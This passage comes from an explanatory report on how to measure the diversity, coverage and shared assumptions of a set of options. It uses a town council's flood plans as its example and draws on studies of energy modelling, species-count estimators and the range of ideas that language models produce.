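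For each of two methods, the researchers also looked for the near-optimal design least like any the method had found. For the method that finds the most and least of each technology, this design had moderate amounts of solar, wind and both kinds of gas. The closest design on the method's list had a lot of wind and no solar. A blend of the listed designs might have come closer, but someone reading the list could easily conclude that a moderate mix wasn't affordable. For hop-skip-jump, the missing design combined high levels of gas, wind and solar, and a reader might have concluded that a lot of wind ruled out the other two.

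ORACLE's first step becomes very slow as the number of designs grows. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) proves that the furthest point is always at a corner of the outer region, so a program only needs to check the corners. In a test on a European electricity model with eight capacities, ORACLE's search for the furthest point took more than eight hours in round 94, while G-ORACLE's never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds. The number of corners could still become a problem with many more capacities.

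The guarantee depends on blending plans, which makes it a poor fit for yes-or-no choices. Half a levee and half a buyout programme may protect nobody, even if each would work in full. The guarantee also covers only the quantities the user chooses to explore. The Swiss study didn't explore every technology in the model, so two designs could differ greatly in an unexplored technology and still look identical.

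In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven stakeholders about the energy supply of a large German university campus and used their objectives to decide what the search should vary. The search produced 691 alternatives, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers ranked them using each stakeholder's stated preferences.

Nguyen and colleagues choose a short list of plans for people who care about time and cost when nobody knows how they would trade one against the other. They score a set by how well people would do if each picked their favourite plan from it, averaged over all possible trade-offs. In an example with seven plans, three are enough because the other four are never anyone's favourite. But the method assumes that people always trade time for money at a fixed rate. One of the four discarded plans takes 10 units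 of time and costs 12, and it is the only one of the seven that would suit someone with a deadline of 10 and a budget of 12.

### A table of decision features

The council has no formal model, but it can still describe its plans by what they would do. Its engineers might fill in a table like this one, where the last column shows who suffers most if the plan fails or the flood is bigger than expected.

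| Plan | Who acts | Instrument | When people must act | Cost | Easy to reverse? | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | Town | Construction | Years ahead | High | No | Riverside homes |
| Flood wall | Town | Construction | Years ahead | High | No | Riverside homes |
| Temporary barriers | Town | Equipment | Hours ahead | Low | Yes | Riverside homes |
| Retention basin | Town | Construction | Years ahead | High | No | Upstream farms |
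| Pumps | Town | Equipment | During the flood | Low | Yes | Low-lying streets |

Each row is a cell in a grid with six features. The behaviour count depends on which features the council uses.

| Features | Behaviour count | Plans that count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 1 | All five |
| Instrument | 2 | Levee, wall and basin; barriers and pumps |
| Instrument, cost and reversibility | 2 | Levee, wall and basin; barriers and pumps |
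| When people must act | 3 | Levee, wall and basin |
| Who bears the risk | 3 | Levee, wall and barriers |
| All six | 4 | Levee and wall |

Adding cost and reversibility to the instrument changes nothing, because everything the town constructs in this set is expensive and permanent. Timing and risk both give a count of three but group the plans differently. The council member who objected to grouping temporary barriers with the levee was thinking about permanence. Those two plans differ on reversibility but match on risk, because the same homes flood if either fails.

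Finer categories can raise the count without any change to the plans. If the council replaced "high" and "low" with exact costs, the levee and the wall would almost certainly fall in different cells, and the count would be five. With enough detail, every plan counts as different, just as it does when a distance cutoff is too low. The council should therefore choose its features and categories before it sees the plans, or at least before it sees the score.

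Leaving out a feature can hide a much bigger difference. If the table covers only timing, cost and reversibility, a plan to buy out the riverside homes would go in the same cell as the levee, because both happen years ahead, cost a lot and are hard to reverse. The council might then discard the buyout as a duplicate. Adding a column for the instrument, which for the buyout is a purchase, or for who bears the risk would separate the two plans. The people living in those homes would probably ask for both columns, which is a good reason to consult them before anyone fills in the table.

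## How much of the option space a set covers

The council can't work out how many options are missing from its set by comparing the plans with one another. An energy modeller can measure what a search has missed because the model defines every valid design, but the council has no such model. It can instead compare its plans with a list someone else has made. It can also have the AI system draft many more plans and see how often a new option appears.

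### Comparing a set with a list

Coverage is the share of the option space that a plan set includes. The option space is every plan that would be valid, whether or not anyone has proposed it. Nobody has a complete list of those, so researchers use a reference set, which is a list of options from outside the plan set:

coverage = (options in the reference set that the plan set includes) ÷ (options in the reference set)

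Kirsten and colleagues define coverage by how many of the valid answers to a question a set includes. They call a set narrow if it includes fewer than some minimum, which they leave open because it depends on what the answers are for. When a question has infinitely many valid answers, as with proofs or plans, they count types of answer instead.

Suppose the council's reference set has eight approaches to flooding: barriers, storage, removal, buyouts, raised houses, insurance, warnings and doing nothing. The council's five plans cover three of the eight, or 38%. Two more levee plans would not change that figure, but a buyout plan would raise it to 50%. Comparing the plans with the reference set also identifies the five missing approaches, which no diversity score can do.

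Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models on requests such as a short article about a well-known physicist. They used six professions and six kinds of request, and gave each request to each model 100 times. They then compared the 6,000 responses for each profession with Wikipedia's lists.

| Profession | People on the list | People named by any model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
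| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

The figures are low partly because the requests asked for well-known people and most of the 4,983 listed composers aren't well known, so even a model that followed the instructions perfectly would have low coverage. A better sign of narrowness is that no model ever named John Williams or Hans Zimmer, two of the most famous living film composers.

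### What a model offers and what it can be pushed to produce

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, the range of answers a model gives when people simply ask, from latent diversity, the range it gives under deliberate probing. To probe a model, they started a new conversation each time, listed the people it had already named, and told it to choose someone else. In one test, GPT-4o named 4 different people in 100 ordinary responses and 79 under probing.

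They also tried two more natural ways of asking for variety. The table compares all four methods after ten answers.

| Method | Average valid names per request | Different names from all ten models together |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question ten times | 2.9 | 227 |
| Exclude earlier names | 7.8 | 275 |
| Keep asking for "a different person" | 8.2 | 511 |
| Ask for ten answers at once | not given | 345 |

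For a single model, excluding names works about as well as asking for someone different. But excluding names pushes different models towards the same less famous people, so their combined list is much shorter than when each is asked for someone different. A council that collects draft flood plans from several AI companies might therefore do better to ask each system for another plan in the same conversation, though a result about famous names is weak evidence about plans.

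Probing is meant to approximate an upper limit on what a model can produce, but it sometimes fails. When GPT-4o wrote stories about well-known poets, it named 21 valid people by default and only 1 under probing, probably because it began to invent poets. Across all models, 22% of probing rounds added no new valid name, usually because the model repeated someone on the exclusion list. Raising the temperature didn't help much either. In one example, a higher temperature changed the title and opening of a story about a chemist, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier.

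### Eighty problems with known solutions

Names are easy to match with a list. In a check of 100 outputs, the labels from Kirsten and colleagues' model judges always matched the final human labels, although half of those outputs were proofs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a reference set of approaches, which is harder. For 80 problems from American mathematics competitions, they collected the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and sorted each problem's solutions into strategy families.

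Two solutions belong to different families if they depend on different decisive steps. In one problem, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, and the task is to count the towers of eight cubes the child can build, leaving one out. One solution relies on the fact that arranging all nine cubes and removing the last one gives every tower exactly once, so the answer is 9! ÷ (2! × 3! × 4!), or 1,260. A solution from a second family counts separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, and adds 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 started from all possible colourings and subtracted the ones that used too many cubes of a colour. The researchers put its solution in the second family, though someone else might have put it in a third.

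The 80 problems had 217 families. Two pairs of people independently coded 30 of the problems and agreed on 93.3% of their decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.865. This is high, but the researchers lined up the coders' provisional labels before checking whether both coders had marked each family as present, so the figure may not reflect some disagreements about where one family ends and the next begins.

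Four models then attempted each problem twice. The first prompt asked for one solution and the second for several distinct strategies. Accuracy below is for the first prompt, and the other figures are for the second.

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct valid strategies | Of these, in the reference set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 | 59% |
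| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 | 46% |

The least accurate model was only five percentage points behind the best, but it found 40% fewer strategies. Coverage was lowest in geometry, where the four models together found 72% of the human strategies, compared with 97% in algebra.

Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, labelled the 924 solutions, and people settled the 184 cases where the coders disagreed on any label. In a sample of the cases where the coders agreed, people accepted nearly all the verdicts on whether a solution was valid but chose a different strategy label for about 15% of solutions. Differences of a few strategies between models, such as DeepSeek's 152 and GPT's 151, are therefore too small to be meaningful. The gap between 184 and 110 strategies is too large to dismiss for this reason, though one of the coders was itself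 being tested and the other came from the same family as the winner.

The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not on the human list, 36 of them in combinatorics and probability. Together they found 175 of the human strategies too, for a total of 225, slightly more than the 217 that people had posted. If we add the 50 new strategies to the human list, people cover 81% of the longer list, the four models together cover 84%, and Gemini alone still covers 69%. The longer list favours the models because all the additions came from them.

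Repeating the request turned up more strategies, but fewer new ones each time. Yang and colleagues ran the second prompt twice more on 20 of the problems, which had 55 reference strategies. The four models' combined total, which counts a strategy once for each model that found it, rose from 144 to 167 and then to 177. After three runs, Gemini had found the most, 39 of the 55 (71%), and Claude had found 30. Three runs are too few to tell where the count would stop rising.

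The problems and posted solutions are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would have made the test easier. But the test also set a high standard, because each reference set combines the strategies of everyone who posted a solution, and a single person would probably have found fewer.

### Who wrote the list

A reference set contains only what its compilers knew and thought worth recording. Competition enthusiasts tend to post a solution when it is neater than the existing ones, so a dull method that works may never appear. Kirsten and colleagues note that Wikipedia gives only 12 of the 200 or more proofs that there are infinitely many primes. A model that produced exactly those 12 would cover 100% of Wikipedia's list but at most 6% of the larger set.

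Kirsten and colleagues argue that a model's coverage of an incomplete list is an upper limit on its true coverage. This holds only if the model is no better at finding unlisted options than listed ones. That assumption is reasonable for famous people, because the unlisted ones are mostly obscure. It is less safe for plans, because a 1990 list of flood measures might leave out measures that every model now suggests.

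A reference set can also favour one group's knowledge, depending on who compiles it. Wright and colleagues matched models' English-language claims about national figures and events with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims that matched the English articles were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local-language articles in five of eight countries, and the other three showed no significant difference. Using only English Wikipedia as the reference set would have hidden this difference.

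If levee engineers wrote the council's reference set, it might contain barriers, storage, removal and a wider river channel. The same five plans would then cover three of four approaches, raising coverage from 38% to 75%. A tenants' group might list help with temporary housing, which neither list includes. The council can't find a neutral list, but it can report who wrote the one it used and calculate coverage against other lists too.

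### Estimating what more drafts would add

Without a good list, the council could sample by giving the AI system the same prompt 50 times, sorting the plans by approach, and counting the approaches that appear only once or twice. If almost every approach has appeared many times, further drafts will probably repeat them, but if many have appeared only once, further drafts will probably produce new ones.

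Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they haven't caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams applied it to animal populations, and how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's works as a sample to study the words he knew but never used. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) traces the simplest estimate to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

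The missing mass is the total probability of everything that hasn't turned up yet, so it is also the chance that the next draw will be new. If approach i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n draws is:

expected missing mass = sum over all approaches of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^n

The council doesn't know these probabilities. The Good-Turing estimate replaces them with a count. If f₁ is the number of approaches seen exactly once, then:

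estimated missing mass = f₁ ÷ n

This works because a plan picked at random from the 50 has an approach missing from the other 49 if, and only if, that approach turned up exactly once. The share of such plans is f₁ ÷ n, so this is also roughly the chance that a fresh plan will take a new approach.

Suppose the 50 plans contain 12 approaches, of which 5 appeared once and 3 appeared twice. The estimated missing mass is 5/50, so about 10% of further plans would use an approach outside those 12.

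The Chao1 estimate answers a different question, which is how many approaches exist in total. If S is the number seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, then:

Chao1 = S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

For the council this is 12 + 25/6, or about 16. A common variant replaces the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1)), which corrects for bias and still works when f₂ is zero. It gives 14.5 for the council.

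Both figures estimate a minimum. The formula is about right if all the approaches are equally common, and too low if some are much rarer than others. Suppose the model can also produce 100 unusual approaches, each in one plan out of 10,000. Together they make up 1% of its plans, so a sample of 50 would more likely than not include none of them. In that case, Chao1 would still be about 16, although the true number would be over 100.

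A third estimate, Good-Toulmin, predicts how many new approaches a further t × n draws would bring:

expected new approaches = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

For 25 more plans, t is 0.5. If the other four approaches each turned up at least six times, the estimate is 2.5 − 0.75, or about 1.7 new approaches. For 150 more plans, t is 3, and a single approach seen six times would contribute −729 to the estimate. This extreme example shows a known weakness. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the estimate performs well up to a doubling of the sample and can become unstable beyond that.

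### How easily the estimates move

All three estimates depend heavily on the rarest approaches, which are also the ones a judge is most likely to sort wrongly.

| Sorting of the same 50 plans | Approaches seen | Chance the next is new | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10% | 16.2 |
| One common plan wrongly counted as a new approach | 13 | 12% | 19.0 |
| Two rare approaches merged into one | 11 | 6% | 12.1 |

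One decision about two plans lowers the estimate from 16 approaches to 12. The council should therefore have a person check every approach that turned up once or twice, which in this example means only 11 plans.

Cleaning the data can do the same damage unnoticed. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 shopping questions to six AI systems 15 times each and counted the companies they mentioned. The original software discarded most one-word names that appeared only once in the pooled answers to a question. Restoring the names that belonged to relevant companies raised the median for one system, Mistral Large, from 31 to 38 companies per question.

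The same audit shows why a curve that levels off doesn't prove completeness. Before the restoration, ten answers contained a median of 93–95% of the companies found in all 15, depending on the system. This calculation, which is the one behind cov@N, compares a sample only with a larger sample from the same source. Żatuchin also used Chao2, a version of Chao1 that counts how many answers each item appears in. For one system, the median estimate of companies still to be found was zero, although on 64% of the questions at least one company had appeared in only one answer. If exactly one item has appeared in one answer and none has appeared in two, the version of Chao2 in the audit adds nothing to the number of items already found.

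The Good-Turing estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites Herbert Robbins's bound of about 1/n on the estimate's average squared error, where n is the number of plans sampled. With 50 plans, the typical error could be as large as 14 percentage points, so an estimate of 10% is compatible with almost nothing being left. A larger sample shrinks this error but may not settle whether a small missing mass is 0.1% or 0.5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to true missing mass right for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

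The formulas also assume independent draws, so the council would need plans from separate conversations with the same prompt. The formulas can't be used on its original five plans, because the system wrote those together in response to a request for options, which makes repeats less likely. If all five had taken different approaches, f₁ and n would both be 5 and the estimated missing mass would be 100%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a related estimate of the total is undefined in this situation.

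### Comparing models with web search

These estimates also help make comparisons fair. If two models each generate 1,000 claims, the samples may include nearly every claim the narrower model would generate but only a small part of what the broader one would. Comparing samples of equal size then understates the difference between the models.

Wright and colleagues dealt with this when they counted models' claims. They gave each model 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics and estimated the completeness of each sample of claims:

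completeness = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × [(n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Every model's sample is then reduced to the completeness of the least complete one before the effective numbers of claims are calculated. The formula for completeness is a refined version of one minus the Good-Turing estimate, and it gives 90% for the council's 50 plans.

Completeness is the share of future draws that would repeat an approach already seen. Ecologists also call it coverage, but it differs from the share of all approaches that a set contains. The council's sample has a completeness of 90%, yet it contains only 12 of at least 16 approaches, or at most about 75%. The missing approaches are rare, so they account for few draws, but a plan's rarity in a model's output is no reason to think it is bad.

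The newest models in the study generally produced more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Small models produced more varied claims than large ones, and models with access to retrieved web pages produced more varied claims than models that relied on memory. But every model was less varied than a web search baseline of up to 40 top Google results per topic. The search results had an average effective number of 3,110 claims, about 19% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model.

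The real gap is probably larger, because the samples of search results were less complete than the models' samples, and the researchers didn't always cut the models' samples down to match. But the comparison is between dozens of authors and one system, so it is good evidence that someone who replaces a web search with one model will see a narrower range of claims, and weaker evidence that models have learned fewer claims. For the council, an hour of reading about what other towns have done could add more to its range of options than another batch of drafts.

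### How many theorems a model knows

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to estimate how much knowledge models have that hasn't appeared in their answers. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged names that led to the same page, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then predicted how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers, using a version of the Good-Toulmin formula smoothed to keep its estimates from swinging wildly.

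| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimate because more of its theorems were rare. Similarly, if a council compares two AI systems, the one with fewer approaches in its first 50 plans might produce more new ones in the next 500.

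Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close when the full sample was up to four times the size of the visible part. But the totals in the table assume 100 times as many further answers, and nobody has checked a prediction that far beyond the data. The answers also weren't fully independent, because the models gave 20 theorems at a time.

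Both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total also rose when the researchers gave clearer instructions or asked for more theorems at once. Because the estimates change with the request, they don't measure what a model knows.

### Options outside the model's reach

All these methods estimate what the same model would produce if given the same prompt repeatedly. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use Chao1 to estimate how many useful instructions their search for better prompts hasn't found yet. They state that the estimate covers instructions their sampling process has yet to draw, not instructions that no process could find.

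Repeated sampling can produce far fewer options than a model is able to name. When Kirsten and colleagues asked Llama 4 for 100 short articles about a well-known physicist, all 100 were about Stephen Hawking. No name appeared just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated number of physicists is one. Under probing, the same model named 58 physicists.

Li and colleagues also counted diseases. Qwen2.5 7B named 763, and the estimate of how many it could name was also 763, which would mean that it had none left to add. The Disease Ontology, the database the researchers used to check the names, lists 11,872. A model can therefore name 100% of its total as estimated from sampling while covering about 6% of an outside list.

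Changing the prompt can change the limit. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 different product ideas for students from a basic prompt, and 4,700 from a prompt that had it list ideas, make them bolder and then describe them. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the model could see its earlier ideas and the researchers counted two ideas as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8. But the limit can't be the number of possible products, since it rose by about a quarter when the prompt changed.

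Larger samples cover more of the option space, up to a point. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, coverage of the space of product ideas kept rising as the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, and it almost reached the human level. Some areas that the students had explored remained hard for the AI to reach. The researchers could identify those areas only by comparing the AI's ideas with the students' ideas. Finding options that a model never produces likewise requires a source other than the model.

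The council can still use the Good-Turing estimate to decide whether to request more drafts. If the estimate is 10%, ten more drafts would add about one new approach, which is worth the time if a draft takes seconds to produce and a minute to sort. If it is near zero, the council would do better to change the prompt, try another model or ask the people who live by the river.

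## Frames and assumptions that all the plans share

The people who live by the river might ask why every plan leaves them there. Comparing the five plans with one another can't reveal that shared assumption, because a feature with the same value in every plan can't increase the distance between two plans or divide them into groups. In the engineers' table of decision features, the entry for who acts was "Town" in all five rows, so adding that column to any other combination of features leaves the behaviour count unchanged. The engineers could see that this feature never varied only because someone had included it in the table.

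A shared assumption is harder to spot than a column with the same value for every plan. Every plan depends on the assumption being true, but none states it, so it isn't in the texts that software compares.

Shared assumptions also limit how much safety extra approaches can add. If the council's three approaches fail independently, each with a 30% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose that all three also need something that has a 10% chance of being false:

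chance that everything fails = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ = 12.4%

A fourth approach that needs the same thing lowers this to 10.7%, and adding more of them can never bring it below 10%. A fourth approach that doesn't need it, and has a 30% chance of failing for other reasons, lowers it to 3.7%.

### Coding each plan's frame

Policy researchers have methods for identifying a document's frame. *Mainstreaming Gender Equality in Europe* (Verloo, 2005) presents critical frame analysis, which compares how European policies frame gender inequality. The method separates a policy's diagnosis (what is wrong, and whose problem it is) from its prognosis (what should happen, and who should do it).

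A related method, "What's the problem represented to be?", has six questions, according to a University of Adelaide summary. They include what problem a proposal represents, what assumptions underlie that representation, and what the proposal does not treat as a problem. Analysts also commit to asking these questions of their own proposals, which is good advice for a council that wrote the request to the AI system.

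For flood plans, four questions cover most of this. The table answers them for the council's set and for two plans with other frames.

| Question | The council's five plans | A buyout | A warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The river gets into the streets | The houses are in the wrong place | People hear about a flood too late |
| Whose problem is it? | The town's | Riverside owners' and tenants' | Everyone's in the flood's path |
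| Who may act? | The town | The town and owners willing to sell | Forecasters and residents |
| What counts as success? | Dry streets | Nobody living in the flood's path | Nobody hurt |

An expert can answer these questions for one plan without seeing the others, which makes the method useful here. However, the list of possible answers has to come from outside the set. If the council drew its categories from its own five plans, each question would have only one possible answer, and the council would learn nothing from the coding.

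A larger set of plans doesn't necessarily include more frames. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* starts from the premise that how people define a problem determines which kinds of solution they treat as feasible. In its randomized trial with 305 MBA students, help from a language model increased the number of alternatives they came up with. The same increase could come from a wider range of frames or from more ideas within one frame.

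Two experts should code the plans separately, so that the council can see how far the answers depend on the expert. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the experts would match if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to plans at random. Suppose two experts code ten plans on who may act. Both answer "the town" for six plans and "someone else" for three, and they disagree about the tenth, so observed agreement is 90%. One expert answers "the town" seven times and the other six times. Expected agreement is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, and kappa is 0.78.

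Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is a poor guide when nearly all the answers are the same, as they are when plans share a frame. In *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), two developers judged whether each of 111 assumptions found in AI-written code was genuine. They agreed 99.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66. Kappa would have that value if both accepted 109, both rejected one and they disagreed about one, because two people who accept nearly everything at those rates would agree 97.3% of the time by chance.

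If both experts give all five flood plans the same answer, expected agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. The council can avoid this by mixing in plans from towns that moved homes or relied on insurance, without telling the experts which are which. Their agreement on the mixture would show whether they can reliably recognize a different frame.

### Compromises and new frames

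An option can be new and still keep the old frame. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, distinguish two ways of adding to a choice between options A and B. A compromise keeps at least one core aim of each option and gives a concrete rule for trading them off. A reframed alternative changes the conflict itself, in one of three ways:

- It introduces a new moral principle.
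- It brings in someone with a stake in the decision whom A and B ignored.
- It changes the time span or the institutions involved.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a levee that would protect riverside homes but push floodwater onto farms downstream. A lower levee, with payments to the farmers whenever the river passes a set mark, would be a compromise. Handing the decision to a body responsible for the whole river would be a reframed alternative, because it changes which institution decides and whose losses count.

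Choi and colleagues assembled 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations that an AI system might face. Besides its two original options, each dilemma has one compromise and one reframed alternative. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered out unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 language models then chose among the four options for each dilemma.

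| Who chose | Alternatives by | Chose either alternative | Chose the reframed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 60.4% | 25.6% |
| People | GPT-5 | 62.2% | 24.5% |
| Models (average) | People | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| Models (average) | GPT-5 | 82.0% | 29.9% |

All 15 models chose GPT-5's alternatives more often than the human-written ones, by between 14 and 52 percentage points. People and GPT-5 wrote alternatives for different dilemmas, so the comparison is only descriptive and doesn't establish that models prefer AI writing. The dilemmas GPT-5 wrote for may have suited a third option better, or its alternatives may have been more specific.

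The steady rate among people counts against the simplest version of that explanation, since better alternatives should have attracted people too. The models could still have responded to something in those dilemmas that people ignored. Settling this would require both sources to write alternatives for the same dilemmas. The models' choices also depended on the prompt. The main prompt asked them to consider whether an option was feasible and helped resolve the conflict. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models in a follow-up test chose the alternatives less often.

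Choi and colleagues also had evaluators score alternatives with a checklist. One item, "frame shift", is whether an alternative changes the structure of the dilemma, for example by adding stakeholders or treating a personal conflict as an institutional one. An expert could apply the same criterion to a flood plan. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the reframed alternatives.

| Checklist item | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
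|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the structure of the dilemma | 60.0 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Introduces a new principle | 66.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Addresses the underlying cause | 69.8 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Is feasible in the scenario | 76.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

Philosophy specialists separately rated the ethics of a sample of alternatives, and the human-written ones again scored lowest, averaging 74.5 compared with 83.1 to 89.2 for the models' alternatives.

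These scores are good evidence that models can change a frame when told to. Their instructions were to offer a new principle, a new way of deciding or a missing perspective, and not to mix A and B. A council that asks for "options for dealing with the flooding" gives no such instruction, so the scores don't show that the five plans it receives will have different frames.

The human baseline was also modest. Writers aimed to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left at most eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. The evaluators who scored the frame shifts came from the same pool of writers, so they weren't independent of the work they judged.

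Plans that reframe a problem can also be less practical. GPT-5 scored highest for changing the structure of a dilemma, but when other raters compared reframed alternatives in pairs for feasibility, they preferred GPT-5's in 43.8% of comparisons and Claude's in 59.3%. A council that asks for reframed plans should check that they would work before counting them as additional alternatives.

### What every plan needs to be true

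Coding a frame depends on someone asking the right questions. Another way to find what the plans have in common is to work from the plans themselves:

1. For each plan, list what has to be true for it to work and isn't in the text.
2. Merge the entries that amount to the same thing.
3. Mark the ones that every plan seems to need.
4. Suppose that each one is false, and check which plans fail.

The second step decides much of the result. The levee plan assumes floods will stay below the top of the bank, the basin plan assumes they will fit in the basin, and the pump plan assumes the water will not rise faster than the pumps can remove it. One very large flood would make all three assumptions false. A workable rule is to merge two assumptions if the same event would break both. Merging too freely produces an assumption such as "nothing unexpected happens", which every plan needs and nobody can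 act on. If the council merges too little, each plan will have its own list and the plans will appear to share nothing.

The council also has to decide what counts as failure before it starts. Here, a plan fails if it would no longer reduce flood harm enough to justify its cost.

| Assumption | Suppose instead that… | Plans that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The water comes from the river | Most damage comes from rain that can't drain away | Levee, wall, barriers, basin |
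| Forecasts give hours of notice | The river rises overnight without warning | Barriers |
| The power stays on | A flood cuts the electricity | Pumps |
| An upstream owner will sell land | The owner refuses | Basin |
| Floods stay within the planned size | A much larger flood comes | All five |
| The town pays for upkeep | The money runs out after ten years | All five |
| People go on living by the river | Most riverside households leave | All five |

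The plans don't all share the first assumption, that the water comes from the river, because the pumps would still work if it came from rain. The negation test corrects the guess in step 3 that every plan shared this assumption, which seemed likely because every plan responds to a river. The pumps therefore give the council some protection even if the river isn't the source.

All five plans share the last three assumptions. Upkeep is easy to miss because no plan is about it, but every plan needs it. Levees erode, walls crack, basins silt up, pumps seize, and temporary barriers need trained crews and dry storage for their panels. Although the five plans take three approaches, they could all fail if the town's budget were tight for a decade.

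The last row is different because the levee would still hold back the river if the riverside households left, but it would be protecting empty plots. If the council counted a plan as failing only when its equipment stopped working, it would miss the shared assumption that these households will stay, and so miss the option of helping them move.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In a much larger flood, a basin would still hold back some of the water after it had overtopped a levee, so an engineer might say the basin plan only partly fails. Recording "partly" is better than forcing a yes or no, because the council may care a lot about which plans fail gradually.

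Both the test and the idea of making assumptions explicit are decades old. RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, in which an assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Planners then look for early signs that an important assumption is failing, actions that would help keep it true, and ways to cope if it proves false. The council could do the same with upkeep, for instance by watching the maintenance budget or putting money into a protected fund.

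Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff's strategic assumption surfacing and testing relies on disagreement between people. Groups with different views each list what must be true of the stakeholders for their preferred strategy to work. They rate each assumption for importance and certainty, then debate the lists. The ratings are useful even for a single set of plans, because many shared assumptions aren't worth questioning. For example, all five flood plans assume that the town will still exist in 20 years, and the council can safely accept that.

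### Software that lists assumptions

Drawing up the lists by hand takes time, and two tools from 2026 try to automate that step. Both were built for software. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption in AI-written code if it meets three conditions:

- The request doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- Another choice would have satisfied the request but made the code behave differently.

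For example, one request asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's program returned their positions instead of the numbers themselves, although the request didn't say which to return.

Wu tested several models on 180 programming tasks, using a reference list of 676 assumptions, and scored them by F1. This score has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are on the reference list) with recall (the share of the reference list that the model finds).

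| Method | F1, right kind of assumption | F1, same assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Two open models combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

The first score gives credit for finding an assumption in the right category, such as error handling. The second also requires the tool's description to be similar to the reference description, as measured by embeddings. The second is nearer to what the council needs, because knowing that a plan assumes 30 years of upkeep is much more useful than knowing that it assumes something about money.

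The wording of the prompt made a large difference in early tests on 30 of the tasks. Asking a model to list the assumptions directly gave an F1 of 0.41, and asking what it would have wanted to clarify before starting gave 0.37. The best prompt asked for every decision in the code that the original request hadn't required, along with a realistic alternative to each, and scored 0.59. The council could easily ask the same about a flood plan.

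Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, look for assumptions in written requirements for software, such as "Doctors can update patient records quickly". Their definition fits plans better than Wu's:

hidden assumptions = what must hold to carry out the requirement correctly − what the requirement states

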